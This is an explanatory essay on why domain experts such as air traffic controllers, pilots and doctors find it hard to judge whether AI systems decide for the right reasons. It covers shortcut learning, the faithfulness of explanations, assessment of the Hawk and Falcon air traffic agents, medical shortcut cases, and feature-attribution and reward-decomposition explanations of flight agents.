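# Why domain experts find it hard to judge whether an AI system decides for the right reasons

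## What does it mean to decide for the right reasons, and what must a person know to judge it?

In human oversight of AI, a person watches what an AI system proposes or does and can accept, correct or stop it. In aviation and medicine, that person is usually a domain expert, someone skilled in the work itself, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, drone operator or doctor. Most domain experts have no training in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. AI specialists, who build and analyse such systems, have that training but rarely fly aircraft or treat patients. A domain expert can often see that a decision is good, but will find it much harder to see whether the system made it for the right reasons, meaning reasons that are relevant to the task and would still lead to good decisions when circumstances change.

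An air traffic controller has two aircraft on crossing tracks. The first needs to climb, but the second is in the way. An AI system proposes turning the second so that it passes behind the first, which can then climb. The controller checks the radar, agrees and gives the instruction. A few minutes later the system proposes a turn for another pair, and the controller has to decide how far to trust it.

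Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use this standard manoeuvre to illustrate good controlling in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The adviser is hypothetical. They write that, as of January 2026, controllers' tools flagged possible conflicts and predicted flight paths but did not suggest what to do. The closest existing tool is probably SMART, unveiled in September 2026 for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It uses more than 200 data sources to recommend routes and schedules to traffic managers, who oversee the airspace as a whole. Controllers still keep individual aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds the software, says of the human operators that "they are the decider, they are the judge." Whether they can fill that role depends on whether they have to judge the outcome, the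 competence of the action, or the reasons for it.

### Outcome, competence and grounds

The outcome of a decision is easier to judge than the reasons for it. NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, requires trainees in its basic course to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the radar shows whether they did.

Competence requires more than a good outcome. The NATS course teaches a fail-safe method: each instruction should keep the aircraft apart even if the controller never issues another one. A turn that worked only because the wind held and the pilot answered promptly is poor controlling, despite its good outcome. Carvell and colleagues put two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, through the college's examination exercises, and instructors wrote reports on three half-hour runs for each. Falcon never let two aircraft come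 too close, yet the assessors found several scenarios in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept all aircraft apart, but the assessors counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents failed on safety, and Hawk failed on it again seven months later, after revisions had raised its other grades to satisfactory.

Instructors seem able to make this kind of judgement about machines roughly as well as about people. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded scenarios, some flown by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was only moderate, but it was no weaker for the agents than for the trainees.

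An adviser can perform well in training and still decide on the wrong grounds. Suppose that in every exercise the imaginary adviser trained on, the aircraft from the west happened to reach the crossing point second. A sound rule would be to turn whichever aircraft will arrive second, but the adviser could have learned to turn the one from the west, which produces exactly the same turns in those exercises. The outcomes would be good and the technique would look right, so an instructor watching would have nothing to mark down. If a strong westerly wind then brought the western aircraft in first, the same turn could point it at the other one.

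A long record without errors is enough to judge an AI system only if future traffic resembles the traffic in the exercises. When the weather, the fleet or the route structure changes, the recorded cases no longer resemble the next one, so people need to ask about the system's reasons for its decisions.

Controllers cannot observe a colleague's reasoning any more than a machine's, but they know how the colleague was trained. NATS trainees spend five months on the basic course, which combines classroom teaching on weather, aircraft performance and law with some 30 simulator exercises, and they sit written and oral examinations. An instructor who sees a trainee make the right turn knows what the trainee has learned about such turns, and can ask why the trainee made it. For the machine version of the course, Carvell and colleagues kept only objectives that a practical exercise can measure, which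 excluded the knowledge that written and oral examinations test. An instructor can therefore infer fairly safely that a trainee who makes the right turn has the right reason, but has much less basis for inferring this about a machine.

Anyone who works with a system forms a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves and why. The risk is that a controller who bases this model on experience with other controllers will assume the system decides for the same reasons a controller would.

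### What training leaves in place of a procedure

Hawk uses rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying the training material; it is not a trained model. When the assessors complained that its plans were short-term, the developers could therefore find the relevant rule and rewrite it. Hawk then identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and its planning grade rose.

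A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which are set during training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a model small enough to set out almost in full. A simulated aircraft has to cross a grid 40 nautical miles square from top to bottom, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step the model receives six numbers, its input features: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The model can then turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or hold its heading.

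The designers set a reward, a numerical score that subtracts 2 for a step away from the target, 200 for entering the zone and 50 for touching the edge of the grid, and adds up to 200 for reaching the target. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, without anyone specifying how to go round the zone.

What comes out is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the simplest kind as π(s) = a: in state s, take action a. Here the policy rests on a neural network that turns the six inputs into three predictions, one for the total reward to expect after each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Between input and output sit two layers of 128 units. A network of that shape has about 17,800 adjustable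 numbers, and none of them reads "stay clear of the zone". (Models that interpret medical images mostly learn from labelled examples instead of rewards, but training leaves the same sort of thing behind.)

The no-fly zone in this exercise has a fixed position, so an agent that had learned to avoid the zone and an agent that had learned to avoid the middle of the grid could fly the same path and earn the same reward. We could tell them apart only by moving the zone. The second agent would be relying on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the task.

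*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea precisely by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part lacks. In use, it adds no information beyond the core part. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how this appears in the behavior of policies that follow instructions in ordinary language. If task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, a policy that follows the cue succeeds on every familiar pairing. When it is given task A with cue B, it attempts task B.

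A domain expert may not be able to rely on an AI specialist to locate the shortcut inside the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) report that shortcuts were spread across the whole of the image networks they studied. The early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious cue, and the late layers by losing the core features. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

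Researchers have since made progress. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, estimated from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" (the units counted) have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls this an important update but does not think it means the problem will soon be solved. Even with a full list of what each part usually does, someone other than the controller would still have to trace which parts determined a particular turn.

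In its guidance on machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists "limits to human comprehension" of their behaviour among the main challenges. It also observes that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which relies on written rules.

### Two bodies of knowledge

Judging the reasons for a decision takes one skill to find out what the decision was based on and another to assess whether that basis was sound.

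Judging whether a reason is sound takes domain knowledge. A controller knows that arrival time at the crossing point matters and that compass direction, by itself, does not. An AI specialist could not be sure, because sectors have agreements with their neighbours about where and at what level traffic crosses the boundary, and one of these might make direction matter. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes how such knowledge helped teams that tackled data-science problems with AI. The human members supplied knowledge that the training data did not contain, spotted flaws in how a model framed a problem, and distrusted solutions that scored well in validation but generalised poorly. Unlike a controller on shift, though, they were building and testing models themselves, so they could act on their doubts.

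Finding out what the decision was based on requires an AI specialist. A specialist would think to ask whether the western aircraft always came second in the training exercises, which might never occur to a controller who has watched a hundred good turns. Specialists also know how far to trust the tools for inspecting a model. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that models may use features people cannot notice, and that saliency maps, which mark the inputs an output is most sensitive to, may fail basic sanity checks or change after tiny changes to the input.

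*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the overseer as typically either a domain expert, who can judge whether outputs are accurate, or an oversight expert, who is trained to detect AI failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists skill among the things an overseer needs, defined as the domain knowledge required to carry out an intervention. That knowledge is enough to stop a bad decision, but not to determine whether a series of good decisions relies on a shortcut.

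The gap matters for blame as well as for safety. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, starts from the usual view that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood enough about the decision. A drone operator who could see what the aircraft was doing, but could not find out why, at best partly meets the second condition.

### Explanations, faithful and plausible

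The usual proposal for closing the gap is to have the system explain itself, or to have a second program explain it. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. The main kinds of explanation, there and elsewhere, are these:

- Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output; on images it appears as a heatmap.
- Reward decomposition splits the reward an agent expects into named parts, such as safety and progress towards the target.
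- A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the situation that would have changed the action: with the other aircraft ten miles further on, no turn.
- A policy summary shows a selection of situations and what the agent does in them.
- A surrogate model is a second, simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the opaque one.
- A policy that is interpretable by design takes a readable form from the start, such as a set of rules or an equation.
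- A verbal explanation states the grounds in sentences.

An explanation in any form can be wrong in a way that is hard for the controller to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people often confuse: faithfulness, which means correctly stating what drove the decision, and plausibility, which means sounding sensible to the reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose the imaginary adviser displays "closing speed, time to crossing point" next to each turn, but the policy in fact responds to the direction of arrival. The controller is reassured because both displayed reasons are excellent. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination where the stakes are high. Domain expertise offers little protection from it, because an expert quickly recognises that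 the displayed reasons are good but can't tell from the display whether the policy used them.

They go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Human reviewers measure plausibility instead. This matters for how aviation researchers plan to test their agents. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes to score interpretability by standard phraseology and logical coherence, with instructors reviewing the agent's solutions for qualities such as how human-like they are. An agent could do well on all of these measures and still be following the western aircraft.

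An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the heatmap gave them no accurate information about how the classifier works.

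Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by experimenting on the model. One test erases the inputs that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. If it does not, the explanation was probably wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task than whether it is faithful at all. AI specialists have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task or model.

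## What can an expert learn from watching what the system does?

A controller who cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful can set it aside and watch what the system does. Instructors judge trainees largely by watching them, and they can judge much of an AI system's competence the same way. Working out the system's reasons is harder, because different reasons often lead to the same decision.

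### What instructors could see in Hawk and Falcon

Hawk and Falcon come from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. They took an examination that Carvell and colleagues call Machine Basic Training. Over a year of workshops, working controllers and instructors helped the team adapt the NATS basic course for software. The team left out communication and human factors (such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake) and kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Developers can run about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from human trainees.

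An instructor watches each run, marks every competency on a four-point scale and writes down the evidence for the mark. An assessor then reads the reports together and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. A single error in safety often lowers the mark sharply.

One agent, Hawk, uses a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the traffic. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. The other agent, Falcon, has no rules for how to direct traffic. It represents each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of waypoints, each with a flight level. An evolutionary algorithm produces variations on these paths, favours the ones that score best for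 safety, efficiency and correct exit from the sector, and repeats the process.

Carvell and colleagues report one round of grades for Falcon and two for Hawk (a pass here means a grade of satisfactory):

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

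Falcon's safety grade is the most telling. Falcon had no losses of separation, so a program that counted them would have given it full marks. The instructors could find problems that this count would miss because the fail-safe standard applies to the instructions themselves, and they could apply it using only the radar and their training.

Examiners also seem to share this judgment. For the 19 recordings that gave the rank correlation of 0.59, Carvell and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.64. This statistic measures agreement among a group of raters, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. When the team repeatedly shuffled each scenario's scores at random, agreement fell well below the real figures. They call the agreement strong, which seems generous, since two instructors can still rank the same run quite differently when the correlation is 0.59.

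The written reports were also precise enough for the developers to act on. In January the assessor noted that Hawk had failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk had not made it circle while it descended. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

The planning grades show how an expert can read too much into good conduct. In August the assessor wrote of Hawk that "forward planning was taking place". But Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance (an instruction to change level or heading). Controllers can only infer from its past clearances whether it behaves as if it had a plan. Falcon, the agent that failed on planning, does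 compute complete plans for an aircraft and for all the traffic that constrains it.

The assessor was justified in passing Hawk, because the grade concerns whether the traffic is handled with foresight, and rules that detect conflicts early and position aircraft in advance can achieve that. But a controller would be mistaken to take the grade to mean that Hawk has a plan for the next ten minutes and to rely on it to follow one.

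Familiar technique has a similar effect. In the January runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because its rules came from experts and its solutions looked like the ones the college teaches. Falcon's highly optimised paths looked less orderly. An examiner has good reason to prefer recognisable technique, since other controllers have to work with the result, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent made its decisions. Controllers will most readily attribute a colleague's reasons to the agent that most resembles a colleague. This would often be fair for Hawk, because its rules did come from colleagues, but a trained network could produce the same turns without any rules from experts.

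### How many cases it takes to tell two policies apart

We can quantify the problem using the imaginary adviser from the crossing-tracks example. Suppose, for illustration, that the sound policy (turn the later aircraft) and the shortcut policy (turn the western one) give the same turn in 98% of crossings, that each crossing is independent of the others, and that a controller watches 30 of them.

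The chance that all 30 look the same under both policies is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.55. More often than not, then, the controller will see nothing that could tell the policies apart. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference, the controller needs the smallest number n for which 0.98ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That number is 149. If the policies agreed in 99.9% of crossings, it would be 2,995. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the rate of disagreement.)

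By the same arithmetic, a clean record should reassure an expert only a little. Suppose a controller starts out thinking the two policies equally likely, then watches 30 turns that are all consistent with the sound rule. The sound policy would produce that record every time and the shortcut policy 55% of the time, so the probability that the adviser is using the sound rule rises from 50% to about 65%. The controller would probably take 30 faultless turns as much stronger evidence than that.

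These figures are also optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that a controller who sees a difference will recognise it. The controller sees only one policy at work. When the adviser turns the western aircraft even though it will arrive first, the turn may still be safe, particularly if the aircraft are far apart, and nothing on the radar shows that this case reveals the difference. To notice it, the controller would have to work out independently which aircraft should turn in every case, and treat an acceptable but odd choice as a clue.

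Assuming that the crossings are independent is also generous, because wind does not change at random from one crossing to the next. If the western aircraft comes in first only when a strong westerly is blowing, the controller learns hardly more from 30 crossings on a calm afternoon than from one. The controller could learn more from ten crossings on ten different days.

Examinations have the same weakness. Hiding the test exercises stops developers from tuning an agent to them, but the agent can still rely on a cue that appears in both the practice and test exercises. Machine Basic Training counts allowing for wind as only partly in scope, and assessors can switch the wind off if an agent can't cope with it. An examination with the wind off could not reveal the imaginary adviser's shortcut. The assessment planned for the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*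 will vary the density of traffic, the geometry of conflicts and the number of aircraft involved in them, which should catch more shortcuts. But this variety helps only if it happens to include cases where the shortcut and the sound rule lead to different decisions.

An expert who can choose the cases can learn much more than one who has to wait for them. A single crossing in which the western aircraft arrives first would distinguish these two policies, provided someone had thought of direction as a possible cue.

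### Good results on bad grounds

In two well-documented medical cases, a model's results looked good but it reached them for bad reasons. The cases are old, and techniques for finding such faults have since advanced, but they show what an expert watching the system would and would not have seen.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

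The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records supported this because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it would have kept asthmatic patients from the hospital care that lowered their risk.

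A doctor who compared the predictions with the patients' outcomes would have found nothing wrong, because the asthmatic patients did survive at the predicted rate. Testing the system on held-back records would not have revealed the fault either, because those patients had received the same care. Unlike compass direction, asthma is relevant to the prediction, but without the special treatment it raises the risk instead of lowering it. The fault was found because someone could read the rule, and anyone with medical knowledge who read it would have questioned it.

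Nobody could read the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that they had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still decided against using the networks, because they had no way of listing all the other patterns of this kind that the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

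Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the old project. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, such as age or heart rate, plus a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. The model again treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Medical knowledge made these curves look wrong, and the researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. To confirm it, they would have needed to find out how hospitals had treated those patients.

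The COVID-19 case involved a more ordinary shortcut. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what such networks learn. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, was therefore correlated with the diagnosis.

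The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker more typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, as if the patient had been positioned differently, also raised the odds. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

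Even the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish images could have come from a shortcut, because patient positioning differed between positive and negative images there too. A radiologist who saw good results at a second hospital, and then at a third, could still be watching a shortcut that worked at all three. Matching the sources more closely did not solve the problem, since networks trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region also did badly on outside data.

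Later work suggests that medical experts may be most useful before training begins. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect one kind of shortcut each. In COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, the networks detected that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the diagnosis. They detected neither cue in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, a network built to detect sharpness won't detect a shortcut that depends on how patients were positioned. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections of X-rays before training and selects a subset for people to review.

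Even AI specialists still find it difficult to detect a shortcut in an existing model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods for correcting image models that rely on one. They point out that the data used to check a model often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development. Most of the correction methods need labels marking which images contain the misleading cue. One automated way to get these labels is to sort a model's heatmaps into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different strategy. This worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. A human observer also has difficulty when few images break the pattern, because the shortcut would show only in those images.

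The method that most consistently improved the models did not need such labels. It alters images just enough to flip the model's answer, then adds them to the training data to weaken the misleading correlation.

A cue can also be present in the training data without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied this in text classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" was associated with contradiction. To find out whether a classifier relied on such patterns, their software had a language model propose candidates and kept those that statistical tests confirmed. It then edited each pattern out of example sentences, without changing the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same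 examples, relied on six.

So even a controller who learned that the western aircraft had always come second in training would not know that the adviser was using direction, because the adviser might have learned the sound rule anyway. To find out, someone has to change the direction, hold everything else constant and see whether the turn changes. Ravuru and Srivastava could automate that step because a program can search for word patterns and edit them. Cues in a radar picture may be harder to list, since they can involve the relation between several moving aircraft.

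### Skill that experts cannot fully put into words

So far the expert has had a clear standard to compare the system with. NATS teaches what it means to ensure separation, and doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Much of a pilot's skill has no such written standard. Bewley, Lawry and Richards observe in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) that experts on fast jets recognise good handling when they see it but cannot always explain why it is good. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to state it in full. Bewley and colleagues accept that a real expert's knowledge is partly explicit, but treat it as wholly tacit to find out how much they can recover without asking the expert for reasons.

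One task in Bewley and colleagues' experiments is to chase another jet that is flying erratically. Experts may agree that the pilot has to balance a quick response against smooth flying, yet have vague and differing ideas of what each means and how much each should count. To run the experiments, the researchers had to write a formula for good chasing. It subtracts points for straying from a distance of 20 units, plus 10 times the error in keeping the other jet in sight, 5 times the roll angle, and 100 points for flying too low. They describe such a formula as one of many equally reasonable choices. A pilot shown this one would have trouble saying whether the roll angle should be multiplied by 5 or by 8.

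The same pilot could probably say which of two flights was better flown, and the method relies on this. An evaluator sees pairs of simulated flights and picks the better one each time. The software assumes that the evaluator has some unstated score G for each flight and usually prefers the higher:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(A) − G(B)) / β))

β sets how often the evaluator makes a mistake. When β is 1, the evaluator has a 50% chance of picking either of two flights with equal scores, and an 88% chance of picking flight B if it scores 2 points higher. As β approaches zero, the chance of picking the higher-scoring flight approaches 100%. The software estimates the scores from the evaluator's choices, then builds a reward tree, a readable set of branching rules that assigns points to each moment of a flight. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite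 evidence that people find it easier to compare two flights than to score one, partly because they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

The trees did about as well as neural networks at guiding an agent to fly the tasks, and with around 20 end points they were short enough to read. But the preferences came from formulas like the one for chasing, not from pilots. In the main 2023 experiments, these formulas never made a mistake and used only features that were available to the tree. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a written standard, but it is still unknown whether it can recover one that a pilot has learned to apply by eye and nobody has written down.

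It is also hard to infer a human's reasons from watching their choices. A reward tree may predict every choice a pilot makes among the flights shown and still use different criteria from the pilot's. If the pilot reads the tree and finds it sensible, that doesn't show that the criteria match, because people can be wrong about what drives their own judgements.

A pilot overseeing an AI system therefore cannot see part of the standard for good reasons. If the system flies in a way the pilot dislikes but cannot fault, the pilot may have noticed a real weakness or only be reacting to an unfamiliar style.

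## What must a pilot know to read an explanation of a flight agent?

A pilot who dislikes how a system flies but cannot identify a mistake could ask why it flew that way. Researchers have built explanations of flight agents for people without AI training, mostly using feature attribution (scoring how much each input influenced a decision) or reward decomposition (splitting the expected reward into parts). Both kinds can be short enough to read in a cockpit, but the pilot must know several things not shown on the display to interpret them correctly.

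### From a depth image to "slow down"

He, Nabil and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a small four-rotor drone to fly to a goal without hitting anything. Ten times a second, a neural network receives a depth image, in which each pixel records the distance to what is in front of the camera. It also receives six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, and the drone's horizontal speed, vertical speed and turn rate. The network outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turn rate. Its first layers condense the image into a short list of numbers, called visual features, which nobody designed. After about 1,000 practice flights among simulated stones, the drone reached its goal on roughly 75% of attempts.

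The explanation rests on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are one of the network's outputs, such as the forward speed. The score for input i is

Φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S count. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the sum equal to the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

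In an example with invented numbers, only the angle to the goal and an obstacle in the image affect the forward speed. The network commands 3.7 metres per second when neither is included, 3.1 with the angle alone, 2.5 with the obstacle alone and 2.3 with both. The angle lowers the speed by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added second, so its score is the average, −0.4. The obstacle lowers it by 1.2 or 0.8, so its score is −1.0. The scores add up to −1.4, the change from 3.7 to 2.3. He and colleagues chose Shapley values partly because the scores always add up in this way.

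The number of groups doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so the researchers use a faster approximation that works backwards through the network once.

A network cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose values to stand in for it. He and colleagues chose the moment after take-off as their reference, with no obstacles in the image, the goal 70 metres straight ahead, and zero speed. Given this reference input, the network commands 3.71 metres per second forward, almost no climb, and a turn to the right of 4.15 degrees per second. Every score explains how a command differs from these values.

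The software then turns the commands into words. It compares each command with the reference command and picks one of three phrases, depending on whether the command is lower, about the same or higher. It then joins the phrases into a sentence such as "slow down, maintain the altitude and turn right".

"Slow down" means that the commanded speed is below 3.71 metres per second, but a pilot would almost certainly take it to mean that the drone is reducing its present speed. In one of the researchers' examples, the phrase appears at the start of a flight, when the drone has just taken off and has no speed to lose. The drone is presumably speeding up, but less quickly than it would if the goal were straight ahead. The wording for turns has the same problem. Because the reference command is a right turn, a gentler right turn could be described as "turn left", depending on how wide the designers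 made the middle band.

The reference also affects which input appears responsible. Suppose the designers in the two-input example had chosen a drone already facing the obstacle as their reference. The obstacle would then be present in every comparison and would score zero. The reference speed would be 2.5, and the angle would account for the whole drop to 2.3. The network, the flight and the command would be the same as before, but the pilot would now read that the obstacle had nothing to do with the lower speed. Both sets of scores are correct for their own reference, but the pilot can't tell from the scores which reference the designers chose.

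### A score describes the model

Later in the same flight, the text reads "slow down, climb and turn right", and a heatmap marks the edge of a stone. The scores show only that the commands depended on visual features that were active in that part of the image. To find out what the features meant, He and colleagues looked at where each was active at two moments of the flight. The feature that contributed most to the climb covered the stone and some of the ground, and the heatmap cannot show which of the two mattered. A pilot will assume the drone climbed to avoid the stone, because a pilot would do the same.

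The air traffic agent described earlier, which flies round a no-fly zone that never moves, can be misread in the same way. Mehmeti and colleagues explain it with a gradient, which measures how much the agent's highest predicted reward would change if an input changed slightly. Near the zone, the coordinates of the zone's centre scored highest, which the researchers took as heightened awareness of the restricted area. But the high score shows only that the prediction would change if someone altered those coordinates. An agent that had only learned to avoid the middle of the grid could produce much the same scores.

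By contrast, Shapley values would have given the zone's coordinates a score of exactly zero at every step if the reference had used the zone's usual position. A controller who saw both charts would need to know how each method works to realise that they do not contradict each other.

An explanation is easier to read if the agent's inputs mean something to the expert. In *Why?* (2021), Mishra, Soni and colleagues built a tool that lets people ask a trained agent why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it would take a given action. They assume that the domain expert understands every input. In their example of choosing drugs for HIV patients, the inputs are measures a doctor knows, such as the number of infected lymphocytes. They left out agents that work from images because finding readable features in pixels was still an open problem. The drone's visual features are unreadable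 in the same way.

He and colleagues call feature attribution "pretty shallow" because it does not explain how the network combines its inputs, and they admit that some of their explanations make no sense. They attribute this to an imperfectly trained model, but a pilot who saw such an explanation in flight would have to work out whether the policy or the explanation was at fault. The team also tested a retrained version of the drone by flying it around a real tree, but they report no test of whether pilots, or anyone else, understood the explanations.

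### Splitting a fighter agent's forecast

Reward decomposition avoids the problem of nameless inputs by explaining a decision in terms of what the designers rewarded. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, applied it to an agent trained for close combat with one other aircraft, and the group extended the work the following year. In the extended version, the agent earns reward for pointing its nose at the target (weight 0.4), being behind it (0.4) and keeping a suitable distance (0.2).

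Like the air traffic agent with the no-fly zone, this one takes the action with the highest predicted total reward, written Q(s,a) for action a in situation s. One number per action gives no clue to what lies behind the preference, so the group trained a separate network to predict each part of the reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

where c stands for a part of the reward, such as pointing or distance. The agent adds the parts up and takes the action with the highest total. The explanation is therefore faithful as far as it goes, because the agent really does calculate its choice from the numbers on display.

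Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has two manoeuvres to choose from and only two parts to its reward:

| Manoeuvre | Pointing | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hard towards the target | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Hold heading and accelerate | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The agent turns because 7.5 is more than 7.0. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that turning gains 3.0 for pointing and loses 2.5 for distance. A pilot can have an opinion about that trade-off, and may well think the agent should have closed the distance first.

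To read the table, though, the pilot has to know that its numbers are forecasts of points, not degrees, metres or probabilities, and that their size depends on the weights the designers picked. The forecasts cover the agent's future as well as the present move, with later points counting for less, and they assume that the agent will go on flying as it usually does. A low distance forecast for turning could therefore come from what the agent tends to do after a turn, even if the turn itself is harmless.

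A pilot can also easily mistake the largest number for the reason. If the example had a third part, for being behind the target, worth 9.0 whichever manoeuvre the agent chose, it would be the largest number in both rows. Yet deleting it would leave the choice unchanged, because only the differences between the rows matter. The air combat group seems to have made this mistake too. They explain one turn by noting that the forecasts for pointing and position were higher than the forecast for distance, but they also report, with some surprise, that each forecast was nearly the same for every action the agent could have taken.

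### What the tactical regions revealed

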